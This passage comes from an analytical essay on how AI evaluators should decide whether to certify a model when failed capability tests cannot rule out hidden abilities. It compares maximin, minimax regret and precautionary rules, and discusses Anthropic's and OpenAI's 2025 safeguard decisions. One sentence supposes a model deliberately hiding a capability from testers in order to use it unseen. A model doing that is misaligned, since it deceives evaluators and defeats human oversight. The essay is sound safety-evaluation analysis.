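Excluding the most extreme priors is a more promising reply. In the example with 98 failed tasks and a 1% chance of a miss, a prior keeps the upper probability high only if it assigns a probability of 0.999..., with roughly 190 nines, to the model being able to do the tasks. Evaluators seem to have little reason to take such a prior seriously. Piatti and colleagues attribute the failure to learn to these near-certain priors, and report preliminary experiments in which excluding them made learning possible. The excluded region can be very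 small, but they regard justifying its arbitrary boundary as the main difficulty.

However, removing extreme priors doesn't help when the discovery rate is unknown. Even if the evaluator starts from a prior of exactly 0.5, the upper probability does not fall, because the test may be almost useless. The evaluator would also need a limit on how often elicitation misses the capability.

The result also has a mathematical limit. *A discussion on learning and prior ignorance for sets of priors* (Benavoli and Zaffalon, 2011) proves that, for a common family of statistical models with one unknown parameter, near-ignorance can coexist with learning from imperfect observations if, and only if, the priors spread over the whole real line. A share of ill patients lies between 0 and 1, so extreme priors can concentrate near an endpoint. An unlimited scale of capability would have no such endpoint. But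 when Benavoli and Zaffalon construct a set of priors that can learn about the mean of a bell curve, they require priors centred far from zero to be correspondingly less confident. This excludes a pessimist who is very sure of a very high value, whom a worst-case evaluator may feel obliged to include.

### Testing without prior probabilities

These problems come from sets of priors, but methods that use no priors can also fail. Classical statistics offers tests with guaranteed error rates, such as a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a hypothesis. Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved in 1956 that such guarantees can be worthless.

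Their theorem concerns tests of the mean of an unknown distribution. It assumes that every allowed distribution has a finite mean, that the mean can be any number, and that mixing two allowed distributions always gives another. Under these conditions, a test's power, the probability that it rejects a false hypothesis, is never greater than its error rate. A test with a 5% error rate therefore detects a false hypothesis at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random one time in 20.

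A version for AI testing shows how the proof works. Suppose evaluators sample n uses of a model, record the loss from each and want to certify the model only if its mean loss is acceptable. They demand that the chance of certifying an unacceptable model be at most 5%. Take a model that never causes any loss, and mix in a rare component:

- With probability 1 − r, a use is harmless.
- With probability r, it causes a loss of M/r.

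The mean loss is now M, and the evaluator can set M high enough to make the model unacceptable. But a sample of n uses misses the rare component with probability (1 − r)^n, which approaches 1 as r shrinks. For 1,000 uses and a component that appears once in a million, that probability is 99.9%. A sample that misses the component is identical to one from the harmless model. The test must therefore certify both models with almost the same probability. Since it may certify the unacceptable model at most 5% of the time, the same limit applies to the harmless one.

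More data don't help, because for any n there is a smaller r. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, state the equivalent result for confidence intervals. If a method is certain to give a finite interval for even one distribution, its chance of covering the true mean is arbitrarily close to zero for some other distributions in the class. They explain that standard methods seem to work because the error shrinks for each fixed distribution as the sample grows, but it doesn't shrink at a common rate across all distributions. An unknown discovery rate λ causes the same difficulty, because each value of λ has a sufficient testing time but no single time suffices for all values.

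An obvious objection is that losses can't be infinite. If they all lie between 0 and 1 on some scale, a component with probability r can change the mean by at most r, and the proof fails. For such losses, Romano and Wolf describe a simple method that gives valid 95% intervals of the sample mean plus or minus about 1.36/√n. After 1,000 harmless uses, the upper limit on the mean loss would be about 4% of the maximum. They also construct an interval that, in large samples, is as narrow as the one from the usual normal approximation. Statisticians have tighter bounds for samples with no failures.

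Even with a known range, the evaluator has to choose the method carefully. Suppose a model causes the maximum loss once in 10,000 uses and no harm otherwise. A sample of 1,000 uses will contain no harm about 90% of the time. The bootstrap, a popular method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, then has only zeros to resample, so its interval contains only zero and misses the true mean. Its nominal 95% interval is therefore wrong at least 90% of the time. An evaluator who sees 1,000 failed elicitation attempts and reports a success rate of zero with no margin of error makes the same mistake.

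The reply also assumes that the sample comes from the same distribution as real use. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) proves that no method based on random test inputs can reliably estimate deployment risk if the inputs that trigger unsafe behaviour are too rare in testing but common in use, even when losses have a known range. One of his examples is a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow and sold to someone in a snowy region. Attackers may create a similar mismatch on purpose, because they look for inputs that testers missed.

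A known range therefore resolves the problem Bahadur and Savage identified, but it does not refute premise 2. The stopping model already caps the loss at 1,100 units, yet the upper probability stays at 50% if λ can be arbitrarily low. In that model, the evaluator has no limit on how much worse the testers' search might be than an attacker's.

### Whether an evaluator should hold such beliefs

An evaluator with a single prior can learn from failure without knowing λ exactly. Suppose the prior probability of danger is 0.5 and λ has an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1, so low rates are more likely than high ones. Averaging e^(−λt) over this distribution gives 1/(1 + 0.1t). The probability of danger then falls to 1% after 980 days, compared with 46 days if λ were known to be 0.1.

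This reply assumes that the evaluator can defend one distribution for λ, and the result depends heavily on how much probability that distribution gives to the lowest values. Suppose the evaluator gives even a 2% chance that elicitation could never reveal the capability in a dangerous model. Starting from a prior of 0.5, failed elicitation can then lower the probability of danger, but never below about 2%, so the evaluator cannot certify the model at a 1% tolerance even with a single prior.

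Philosophers use the term "belief inertia" for cases where a set of probabilities fails to respond to evidence. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. If the set includes every prior that the evidence allows, then even after 500 heads and 500 tails, the probability of heads on the next flip can still be anything between 0 and 1. The philosopher James Joyce, who defends sets of probabilities, accepts this. In a passage Vallinder quotes, he writes, "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance". On Joyce's view, learning requires some prior opinion about how data should change one's beliefs, and a person who knows nothing about the coin has no such opinion.

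Vallinder proves that excluding extreme starting probabilities isn't enough to prevent inertia. Suppose every prior must put the probability of heads between 20% and 80%. One permitted prior is equivalent to having seen 3,000 heads in 4,000 imaginary flips, so it starts at 75%. After 500 heads in 1,000 real flips, it has moved only to 70%. A prior based on 400,000 imaginary flips, also 75% heads, would be at 70% after 100,000 real flips, half of them heads. Every value between 20% and 80% therefore remains possible, whatever the data. The imprecise Dirichlet model avoids the problem with directly observed data by fixing the number of imaginary cases. In the stopping model, allowing an arbitrarily low λ has the same effect as allowing an arbitrarily large number of imaginary flips, because both let a moderate starting belief resist any given amount of evidence.

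Vallinder concludes that inertia would affect almost all beliefs if rational people had to include every probability function compatible with their evidence. He considers this a decisive reason to reject that requirement, and says that people must then choose their initial set of functions partly by judgment. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley 2022), however, argues that inertia isn't an issue for a large class of imprecise beliefs. *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences* (Moss 2020) proposes to solve the problem by constraining the set as a whole.

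If Vallinder is right, the evaluator doesn't have to consider every discovery rate above zero, and can set a minimum by judgment. Failed tests would then lower the upper probability, at a speed that depends on the minimum. But the evaluator can't get that minimum from the failures, because a lower discovery rate always makes them at least as likely. The evaluator needs other evidence about how well elicitation works, or has to defend the choice without it.

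## What maximin then prescribes: endless testing or immediate refusal

Premise 3 of the degeneracy argument, that maximin depends only on the worst case, is true by definition. Together, the premises show that failed tests can't turn a refusal into a certification, but they don't settle whether the evaluator should keep testing, refuse at once or even certify the model without testing it. That depends mainly on whether the rule penalizes testing.

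### Testing without a price

Many evaluators would set a tolerance. They would keep testing until the upper probability of danger fell below 1% and then certify, or refuse if they found the capability first. But if the prior can be anything up to 50% and λ can be any positive number, the upper probability stays at 50% however long they test without finding the capability, so the condition for certifying is never met.

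Testing can still end if the model is dangerous, because testers find the capability after 1/λ days on average. That is 10 days at λ = 0.1 and about 27 years at λ = 0.0001. If the model is safe, there is nothing to find and testing never ends, so testers who follow the rule can reach a decision only about dangerous models.

In practice, testing stops when the money runs out or a release date arrives. An evaluator who then refuses to certify the model gives it the same verdict whether or not the testers found anything, and one who certifies it has abandoned the maximin rule. Testing without a deadline is much like refusing, since nobody benefits from a model that is never released.

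### Testing with a price

Suppose now that each day of testing adds a loss of c, as in the stopping model. Refusing leads to a loss of B, and certifying a dangerous model leads to a loss of L. The highest prior in the ambiguity set is p̄, and λ is any positive number. The table shows the worst expected loss of four plans, using the earlier values c = 1, B = 100 and L = 1,100.

| Plan | Worst expected loss | If p̄ = 50% | If p̄ = 5% |
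|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse at once | B | 100 | 100 |
| Certify at once | p̄L | 550 | 55 |
| Test for 32 days, then refuse | 32c + B | 132 | 132 |
| Test for 32 days, then certify if nothing turns up | 32c + p̄L | 582 | 87 |

The last row determines the maximin choice. If the model is dangerous and λ is close to 0, 32 days of testing will almost certainly find nothing, and the evaluator will certify a dangerous model after paying for all 32 days. Testing for any number of days adds its cost to the worst-case loss without reducing that loss. Under maximin, the evaluator therefore never tests, but refuses at once if p̄L is greater than B and certifies at once if p̄L is smaller.

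A more elaborate plan can't do better, even if it chooses the final decision by coin toss. Under the distribution with prior p̄ and λ very close to 0, the testers almost never find anything, so any plan amounts to certifying with some probability q and refusing otherwise. Its expected loss is close to q·p̄L + (1 − q)B plus the cost of testing, and this sum can't be less than the smaller of p̄L and B.

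The degenerate rule isn't always cautious, since an evaluator whose priors go no higher than 5% certifies this model without testing it. If tests were free, the plan in the last row would tie with certifying at once, and the evaluator should prefer that plan because testing sometimes catches a danger. But the evaluator would always have the same reason to add another free day, so the testing would again never end.

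When p̄ is 50%, maximin prescribes refusal because the evaluator can't rule out low discovery rates, not because of the cost of testing. If the evaluator knew that the discovery rate λ was 0.1 per day, testing for 46 days and then certifying would have a worst expected loss of about 83, which beats refusing. Maximin would favor testing over immediate refusal only if the evaluator could rule out rates below about 0.06 per day, the rate at which testers take 16 or 17 days on average to find the capability.

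*When Ignorance is Bliss* gives a related result about people who know how likely an outcome is but not how some observation bears on it. The action that is best on the prior alone has the same expected payoff however the observation relates to the outcome, while every other action does worse under some relationship, so ignoring the observation is the worst-case optimum. An evaluator who has settled on a prior of 20%, but has no idea whether failed elicitation is evidence of safety, is in nearly the same position, except that a successful test is conclusive.

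The stopping model leaves out one benefit of testing: a discovery can show developers which safeguards to build. That might justify some testing even if the evaluator was going to refuse anyway, though it would not improve the AI model's chances of certification.

### Savage's ladder

Leonard Savage made a similar complaint in a 1951 review of Wald's book on statistical decisions. He called the worst-case rule "ultra-pessimistic" and objected that it can lead people to act as though they knew nothing, however much relevant experimenting they had done. The econometrician Charles Manski quotes the passage in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*.

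Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, illustrates the problem with a man who suspects that his ladder is defective. Replacing it loses him 1 unit of utility whether or not it is sound. Using it gains him 1 unit if it is sound and loses him 10 if it isn't. Under maximin, he replaces the ladder, and Savage points out that he does so even when tests tend to show that it is sound.

Suppose he can test the ladder for free, and a defective one passes only 1% of the time. If he uses the ladder whenever it passes, his expected payoff with a defective ladder is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10), or −1.09. Throwing it away guarantees −1. A better test narrows the difference, but under maximin he still throws the ladder away unless the test is perfect, in which case the two plans tie.

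Refusing a model corresponds to throwing away the ladder. Measured from the best possible outcome, the ladder problem has B = 2 and L = 11. However, the man knows exactly how reliable his test is, so his trouble comes from judging each plan by its worst state rather than from an unknown λ. Ignoring probabilities in this way has the same effect as holding vacuous beliefs about whether the ladder is defective.

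In Manski's medical version, a planner knows the success rate of an existing treatment and can run a trial of a new one. Any rule that sometimes adopts the new treatment will occasionally adopt it by chance when it is worse, so only a rule that never adopts it guarantees the existing success rate. Maximin therefore keeps the old treatment even if it cures half of all patients and the new one cures 95 of the 100 people in the trial.

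Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a more general theorem. A policymaker must choose between a new policy and the status quo after seeing some data. Keeping the status quo whatever the data show is maximin-optimal under two conditions:

- In at least one possible state of the world, the new policy is no better than the status quo.
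- The status quo's worst payoff over those states is also its worst payoff over all states.

The proof starts with the states where the new policy is no better than the status quo. In those states, no rule for using the data can beat the status quo, so no rule can guarantee more than the status quo's worst payoff there. By the second condition, never adopting the policy guarantees exactly that payoff.

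If refusal is the status quo, both conditions hold in the stopping model, because the AI may be dangerous and refusing loses B in every state. The second condition could fail if refusing could also lead to disaster, a possibility precautionary rules must address too. Montiel Olea and colleagues add that if both options can be arbitrarily bad, every rule is typically maximin-optimal, so maximin can't be used to choose between rules.

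"Partial identification" in their title means that even unlimited data might not reveal which option is better. Capability testing has this problem if λ can be exactly 0, because a dangerous model that no test can expose produces the same results as a safe one. But the theorem about maximin also holds without partial identification. Maximin can ignore even data that would eventually settle the question, as in Manski's trial.

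Montiel Olea and colleagues show that, with normally distributed data and partial identification, no rule, however eccentric, has an alternative that does at least as well in every state and better in some. An evaluator therefore can't reject a rule that ignores its data on those grounds, and has to object to maximin itself.

The theorem about maximin applies to states without prior probabilities. It no longer applies if the evaluator knows λ and can cap the prior at 50%, so the maximin choice is then 46 days of testing.

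### More ambiguity, then no testing

As the range of priors widens toward vacuous beliefs, maximin prescribes longer testing at first, then abruptly switches to immediate refusal. In the stopping model with λ known to be 0.1, it prescribes up to 46 days of testing if the highest prior is 50%, up to 57 days if it is 75%, and refusal on the first day if it is 80%. A more pessimistic evaluator needs more evidence before certifying, and beyond a prior of about 76% that evidence is not worth gathering.

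In *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, Epstein and Ji (2019) found the same pattern when they let the subject in Ellsberg's experiment learn about the unknown urn before betting. In their numerical example, she knows that either 37.5% or 62.5% of the urn's balls are red. For a fee that grows with time, she can watch a noisy signal that tends to rise if most balls are red and fall if they aren't. The probability of a red majority can be anything from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2, so ε measures the ambiguity.

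She pays to learn if ε is below the cutoff of 0.0488. At 0.04, for example, the probability ranges from 48% to 52%, and she pays. At 0.05, it ranges from 47.5% to 52.5%, and she bets on the known urn without looking at the signal.

Two effects produce this result. A subject who judges by the worst case expects the signal to reveal the majority colour slowly, and more slowly as ε rises. She also needs stronger evidence before she will bet on the unknown urn. So only a long period of learning would be useful, and at some point that becomes too expensive.

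Ambiguity barely lengthens learning in this example. If neither colour had a majority, Epstein and Ji's formulas give an average learning time of 0.607 units with no ambiguity and 0.609 just below the cutoff, before it drops to zero. The size of the effect depends on the costs and payoffs, but the drop occurs with a range of only five percentage points, far narrower than the range under vacuous beliefs.

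Epstein and Ji also apply their model to a choice between two statistical hypotheses. There, stopping can be optimal under the worst-case rule even though every member of the committee, acting on her own prior, would continue testing. Each member expects the signal to support whichever hypothesis she thinks likely, but the rule relies at each moment on whoever expects the latest evidence to reverse. An evaluator therefore can't predict what maximin will do by working out the best plan for each prior separately.

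### When the worst case changes sides

The most pessimistic prior in the stopping model is always the highest one, because refusing costs B whether or not the model is dangerous. Auster and colleagues note that an ambiguity-averse decision maker in such a problem behaves exactly like a Bayesian with the worst prior. Their results depend on a different assumption, which in capability testing would mean that refusing a safe model is worse than refusing a dangerous one. This is plausible, since people lose little when they can't use a model that would have harmed them.

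Suppose that refusing a dangerous model carries no loss and refusing a safe one still carries a loss of 100. Let λ be 0.1, let the priors range from 5% to 50%, and keep the other values. An evaluator who could commit to a binding plan on the first day would test for up to 37 days and then certify. If the model is safe, the loss is 37, all from testing. If the model is dangerous, the loss is also about 37, with 10 from testing, which usually ends early with a discovery, and 27 from the chance of missing the danger. This plan minimizes the worst-case loss because a longer one would increase the loss with a safe model and a shorter one would increase it with a dangerous model.

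By day 37, the losses from earlier testing can no longer be avoided, so the evaluator only has to choose between certifying now and continuing to test. Certifying causes no loss if the model is safe and a loss of 1,100 if it is dangerous. The committee member who started at 50% is now at 2.4%, but she wants to continue until she reaches 0.9%, which takes another 10 days. Under maximin, the evaluator now follows her advice and departs from the plan.

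At the start, the lowest prior gives the worst case for a plan longer than 37 days, because under that prior the search would probably be wasted effort. By the end, the highest prior gives the worst case for stopping. This switch explains the prolonged testing that Auster and colleagues find late in the process. A Bayesian with a prior of 5% would have stopped after 17 days.

It also explains the hasty stopping that Auster and colleagues find earlier in the search. An evaluator who foresees the overrun can't prevent it by making a promise they will later want to break. Instead, they give themselves a small chance of stopping before it happens. With these numbers, the evaluator certifies the model at random between about day 3 and day 10, at a rate of roughly 0.4% a day. The total chance of certifying early is only about 3%, but any such chance is odd for a cautious rule. It arises because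 the evaluator is balancing the risk of a long search if the model is safe against the risk of great harm if it isn't.

More ambiguity strengthens both effects. If testing is also fairly expensive, the solution can include a phase in which the evaluator doesn't test and chooses randomly between certifying and refusing. At lower levels of ambiguity, tests that find no hidden capability still lead to certification in this model, because λ is known and no prior is close to 1. The rule wastes effort and sometimes stops too soon, but it isn't degenerate.

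### Minimising regret instead

Savage's remedy was to measure regret instead of payoff. An option's regret is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available in the same state, and the minimax-regret rule chooses the option whose highest regret is lowest. Using a defective ladder has a regret of 9, while throwing away a sound one has a regret of 2. If the free test passes all sound ladders and 1% of defective ones, using the ladder whenever it passes has an expected regret of 0.09 if it is defective and 0 if it is sound, so the test now changes the decision.

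The same remedy works for capability testing if λ is known. With λ = 0.1, the usual losses and vacuous beliefs about danger, the minimax-regret rule is to test for up to about 36 days and then certify. Its highest expected regret, including the loss from testing, is about 36, compared with 100 for refusing at once. In Manski's trial, the rule comes close to choosing the treatment with the higher observed success rate.

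An unknown discovery rate defeats it. Suppose certifying a dangerous model costs L = 100, refusing costs B = 1, beliefs about danger are vacuous and λ may be 0. The evaluator has already tested for some time and found nothing. If the model is dangerous, the best choice is to refuse, so certifying has a regret of 100 − 1 = 99. If it is safe, the best choice is to certify, and refusing has a regret of 1. An evaluator who certifies with probability q therefore has an expected regret of

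- 99q if the model is dangerous
- 1 − q if the model is safe.

Raising q increases the first and reduces the second, so the higher of the two is lowest when they are equal, at q = B/L = 1/100. Since a dangerous model with λ = 0 would have passed every test, the calculation is the same after a day of failed elicitation as after ten years. If the evaluator hasn't tested yet, testing would only add its cost to the regret in both states, so the rule recommends no testing.

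*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), also by Manski, gives a formula for dividing a population between two treatments when only bounds on their payoffs are known. The formula produces the same 1% here. If the decision can't be divided or randomised, minimax regret selects refusal, because its maximum regret is 1 rather than 99.

The table compares the two rules at the earlier values of c = 1, B = 100 and L = 1,100, so B/L is about 9%. Where the evaluator has a set of priors, the table uses a version of minimax regret that *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes. This version averages regret under each prior and takes the highest average.

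| Priors allowed | Discovery rates allowed | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 0.1 only | Test for up to 46 days, then certify | Test for up to 36 days, then certify |
| Anything below 100% | 0.1 only | Refuse at once | Test for up to 36 days, then certify |
| Up to 50% | Anything above 0 | Refuse at once | Certify untested with probability 9% |
| Anything below 100% | Anything above 0 | Refuse at once | Certify untested with probability 9% |

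A 9% lottery over whether to release a possibly dangerous model would be hard to defend in public. Giving the model to 9% of users would be easier to explain, but the two are equivalent only if harm is proportional to the share of people exposed, which would not hold if a few users could cause the whole catastrophe.

Montiel Olea and colleagues find that randomising is often unavoidable. In the class of problems they study, if the data leave enough doubt about which option is better, there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules, and all the ones they consider natural involve randomising for some results. They also identify the rule that randomises least, because policymakers may be reluctant to randomise.

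Their main example also shows that assuming a limit on the unknown would give the data some influence. A government wants to know whether a policy tried in other countries would work at home, and it assumes a limit on how much the policy's effect can differ between countries. If the effect in the most similar country can differ from the effect at home by at most about 1.25 times the standard error of that country's estimate, the minimax regret rule is a simple cutoff for adopting or rejecting the policy. If a larger difference is possible, the rule randomises over a range of results, and as the limit rises further, the probability of adopting the policy approaches one half for any given result. The corresponding limit for an AI model would be a cap on its headroom.

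Some critics doubt that minimax regret is much better than maximin at using information. Giovanni Parmigiani showed in 1992 that a minimax-regret agent will sometimes refuse to pay anything for a relevant experiment. Sadler (2012), in *Minimax and the Value of Information*, replies that the same is true of Bayesians. He also finds that in some problems no experiment has any value under maximin, whereas there is always some hypothetical experiment that a minimax-regret agent would pay for. In capability testing, a search with a known and reasonably high discovery rate would be such an experiment. Whether anyone can provide such a search depends on elicitation, whichever decision rule is used.

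Another objection, which Manski credits to the statistician Herman Chernoff, is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision between the others. Suppose that refusing a model causes a loss of 10, and that releasing it with restrictions causes a loss of 22 if it is dangerous and none if it is safe. The highest regret is 10 for refusing and 12 for restricted release, so the evaluator refuses. Now add the option of publishing the model's weights, which causes a loss of 40 if the model is dangerous and a gain of 5 if it is safe. The regret of refusing a safe model rises to 15, because publishing it would have gained 5. The highest regret is still 12 for restricted release and is 30 for publishing, so the evaluator switches from refusal to restricted release.

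Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise in 1951, which *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) describes as a weighted average of the worst and best possible outcomes. With vacuous beliefs, L = 100 and B = 1, an evaluator who gives the worst outcome weight w assigns a loss of 100w to certification and 1 to refusal. They certify if w is below 1% and refuse if it is above. If λ may be 0, testing first only adds to the loss, so they decide without testing. The weight acts like a prior probability of danger, except that tests that find nothing don't lower it.

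## Precautionary rules and the demand to rule a danger out

Governments and AI companies usually justify caution by appealing to precaution, the idea that people should act against a serious threat before they have proof of it. The argument against maximin applies only to rules that compare options by their worst expected outcomes, so it may not apply to precautionary rules.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two well-known statements of the principle. According to the 1992 Rio Declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the 1998 Wingspread Conference. They held that people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect,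 and that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof.

### Harm, evidence and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts: a harm that an activity might cause, a standard of evidence linking the activity to the harm, and a remedy to apply once the evidence meets that standard. The table compares three rules for capability testing. All three concern the same harm, a catastrophe that the model makes possible, but they differ in the evidence they require and the remedy they prescribe.

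| Rule | Evidence that triggers the remedy | Remedy | Result if failed tests can't lower the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse unless danger is ruled out | Danger remains possible | Refusal | No model ever passes |
| Refuse on proof of danger | A successful test | Refusal | Every model passes unless testers find something |
| Add safeguards while danger is not ruled out | Danger remains possible | Safeguards in proportion to the threat | The model comes out with safeguards that stay in place |

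The rule "refuse unless danger is ruled out" fails even without maximin, since the evaluator never compares expected losses. If ruling out danger means reducing its probability to zero, the rule fails even when the evaluator knows the discovery rate λ, because e^(−λt) never reaches zero. If it means reducing the probability below a tolerance such as 1%, the rule still fails when λ might be arbitrarily low.

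Requiring proof of danger avoids this problem but rewards careless testing, because a developer who tests a model for one afternoon is more likely to get approval than one who tests the same model for a year.

A milder change is to give evidence of danger more weight than evidence of safety. The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a similar "heuristic of fear" that favours pessimistic forecasts. If an evaluator counts each day of failed testing as half a day, the 32 days of testing in the first worked example become about 64. Any fixed discount lengthens testing without making it endless. Critics object that discounting evidence on only one side will distort beliefs over time. Defenders reply that regulators aim to prevent harm, not to find the truth.

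The rule that adds safeguards changes the remedy instead. Suppose safeguards add a loss of 20 units, including the loss from legitimate requests they block by mistake, and prevent 90% of the expected harm from a dangerous model. With priors up to 50% and the usual losses, releasing the model with safeguards has a worst expected loss of 20 + 0.1 × 550, or 75. The worst expected loss is 100 for refusing and 550 for releasing without safeguards, so even a maximin evaluator would release the model with safeguards.

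But if λ might be arbitrarily low, tests that fail to find the capability never justify removing the safeguards. The evaluator has found an acceptable way to release the model without certifying that it lacks the capability.

The result also depends on knowing how well the safeguards work. With these numbers, they must prevent more than about 85% of the expected harm, and testers check that by attacking them. Failing to break a safeguard leaves the same doubt as failing to elicit a capability. If the worst case includes an undiscovered attack that defeats the safeguards completely, the loss from releasing the model is 570, and refusal is again the better choice. Developers can probably learn more about safeguards than about headroom, because they design the safeguards, watch them in use and repair them. But repair comes too late if a single failure is catastrophic, and safeguards around a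 model do nothing once someone has stolen its weights.

### Restricting the worst case to realistic threats

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, defended maximin as a form of precaution in 2006, but only for some decisions. Without restrictions the rule can be absurdly timid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option that pays 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and another that pays 15 or 5. Maximin selects the option that pays 7 or 6, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore borrowed four conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls:

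- Decision makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Open-ended headroom meets the condition about probabilities, because an evaluator who can't set a lower limit on λ can't reliably estimate how likely a failed search was to miss something.

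The condition about gains is harder to meet. In the stopping model, refusing guarantees a loss of 100, which certifying a safe AI model would avoid. People might care little about avoiding that loss if the new AI model is only slightly better than those they already use, but not if it would speed up the search for new medicines. According to the encyclopedia, Aldred takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are too bad for any potential gain to outweigh. A pandemic that killed millions might qualify. On that reading, the ratio B/L no longer determines the decision, because the evaluator refuses to put the two losses on one scale.

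Certifying a dangerous model can have an unacceptable outcome. But maximin is reasonable only if the minimum it guarantees is also acceptable, so refusing to certify must not itself risk a catastrophe.

Most of the argument depends on whether the threat is realistic. The lack of a known limit on a model's capability is not evidence that the model has any particular capability. David Resnik, who proposed a precautionary principle based on "reasonable measures", wants scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, and accepts grounds such as precedent and analogy. He adds that a plausible threat need not be even minimally probable. Hidden capability in general passes this test easily, since the GPT-4 Turbo and Morse code cases are precedents.

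The hypotheses that paralyse maximin are more extreme, with discovery rates so low that ten years of testing would find nothing. If the concern is misuse by people, a capability that hard to find is dangerous only when attackers can find it far faster than testers. An evaluator following Gardiner could set such a hypothesis aside until someone gave a reason to expect attackers to be that much faster, such as their fine-tuning a stolen model. Another possible reason to consider it is that the model might deliberately hide the capability from testers, because it could then use the capability without any human finding it.

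With this restriction, premise 1 needs evidence of its own. The restriction doesn't specify where the line between realistic and unrealistic possibilities falls, a question that formal thresholds for ignoring hypotheses try to answer. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also denies that Gardiner's principle matches people's intuitions about the main environmental cases, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation match them better.

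### When refusing is dangerous too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precaution it seems to recommend. A regulator who blocks a drug spares patients its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease it would have treated. Withholding an AI model can likewise delay a medicine that someone would have developed with it.

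Refusal could also let a less careful rival take the lead. Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that a pause by one company would change who leads without bringing about the wider deliberation needed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, adds that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, so outsiders have reason to ask how close the rivals are. But an evaluator who keeps every hypothesis nobody has refuted also has to keep the hypothesis that refusal would put a less careful developer ahead.

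When refusing an AI model might also be dangerous, the demand to rule out danger is contradictory, because it prohibits both releasing the model and refusing it. If the worst expected loss from refusing also reached 550 in the stopping model, maximin would rank refusing the AI model equally with certifying it without testing.

The philosopher Daniel Steel replied in 2014 that precautions must be proportional, and divided proportionality into consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the precautionary principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the consistent precautions.

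The consistency requirement means the evaluator has to choose a suitable standard of evidence. If the bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a remedy, hardly any remedy is consistent, because someone can always describe a catastrophe that might follow from it. Under a higher standard, such as a scientifically plausible mechanism, some remedies are consistent. Refusing to release the model might be consistent if no competitor is close to building a similar one, but not if a reckless competitor is a month behind. Release with strong safeguards could be consistent in both cases, and efficiency favours it if it costs less than refusing.

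Steel's reply therefore answers the charge that precaution always contradicts itself, but it doesn't make failed tests more informative. The evaluator still needs other evidence to say which threats have a plausible mechanism, and may have to refuse if no available safeguard is good enough.

### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which became stricter as models became more capable. The relevant threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained at the time that it had to move up a level if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. This put the burden of proof on showing that the model was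 safe.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having established that the model needed it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks, and that some outside testers said it behaved unlike any model they had tested. The company therefore "could not rule out the need" for the stricter standard.

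Anthropic released Opus 4 with added protections rather than withholding it. It added classifiers, separate models that screen what users ask and what Claude answers. At first these targeted only biological weapons. Anthropic also monitored use, paid people to report ways around the protections and tightened security around the model's weights. The company could remove or relax the protections if later testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, so the model's failures on tests could still affect the decision.

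The trigger was more than a bare possibility of danger. Claude Sonnet 4 also improved on Sonnet 3.7, but Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold. An evaluator who kept every unrefuted hypothesis could not have separated Sonnet 4 from Opus 4 in that way, because Sonnet 4 might also have had undiscovered abilities.

The same difficulty arises one level up. Anthropic could release Opus 4 because it ruled out the need for ASL-4, as its policy required. But if no limit on headroom is credible, an evaluator who can't rule out the need for ASL-3 can't rule out the need for ASL-4 or any higher level either. Anthropic had left those levels largely undefined. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, the company had also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. A developer that adds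 safeguards in proportion to a threat with no upper limit must therefore refuse to proceed after all.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for users. OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, defines "High" biological capability as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this. It applied the High safeguards anyway because earlier models were "on the cusp" and the agent was somewhat better. Each recent gain looked minor, but OpenAI believed that such gains could add up to High capability.

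The test results were mixed. On open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, the agent scored higher than OpenAI's other models but below the median expert's 42%. On obscure practical questions, every model tested beat the 80th-percentile PhD expert's score of 63%, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio chose ten questions that required extensive literature searches and OpenAI's earlier o3 model usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

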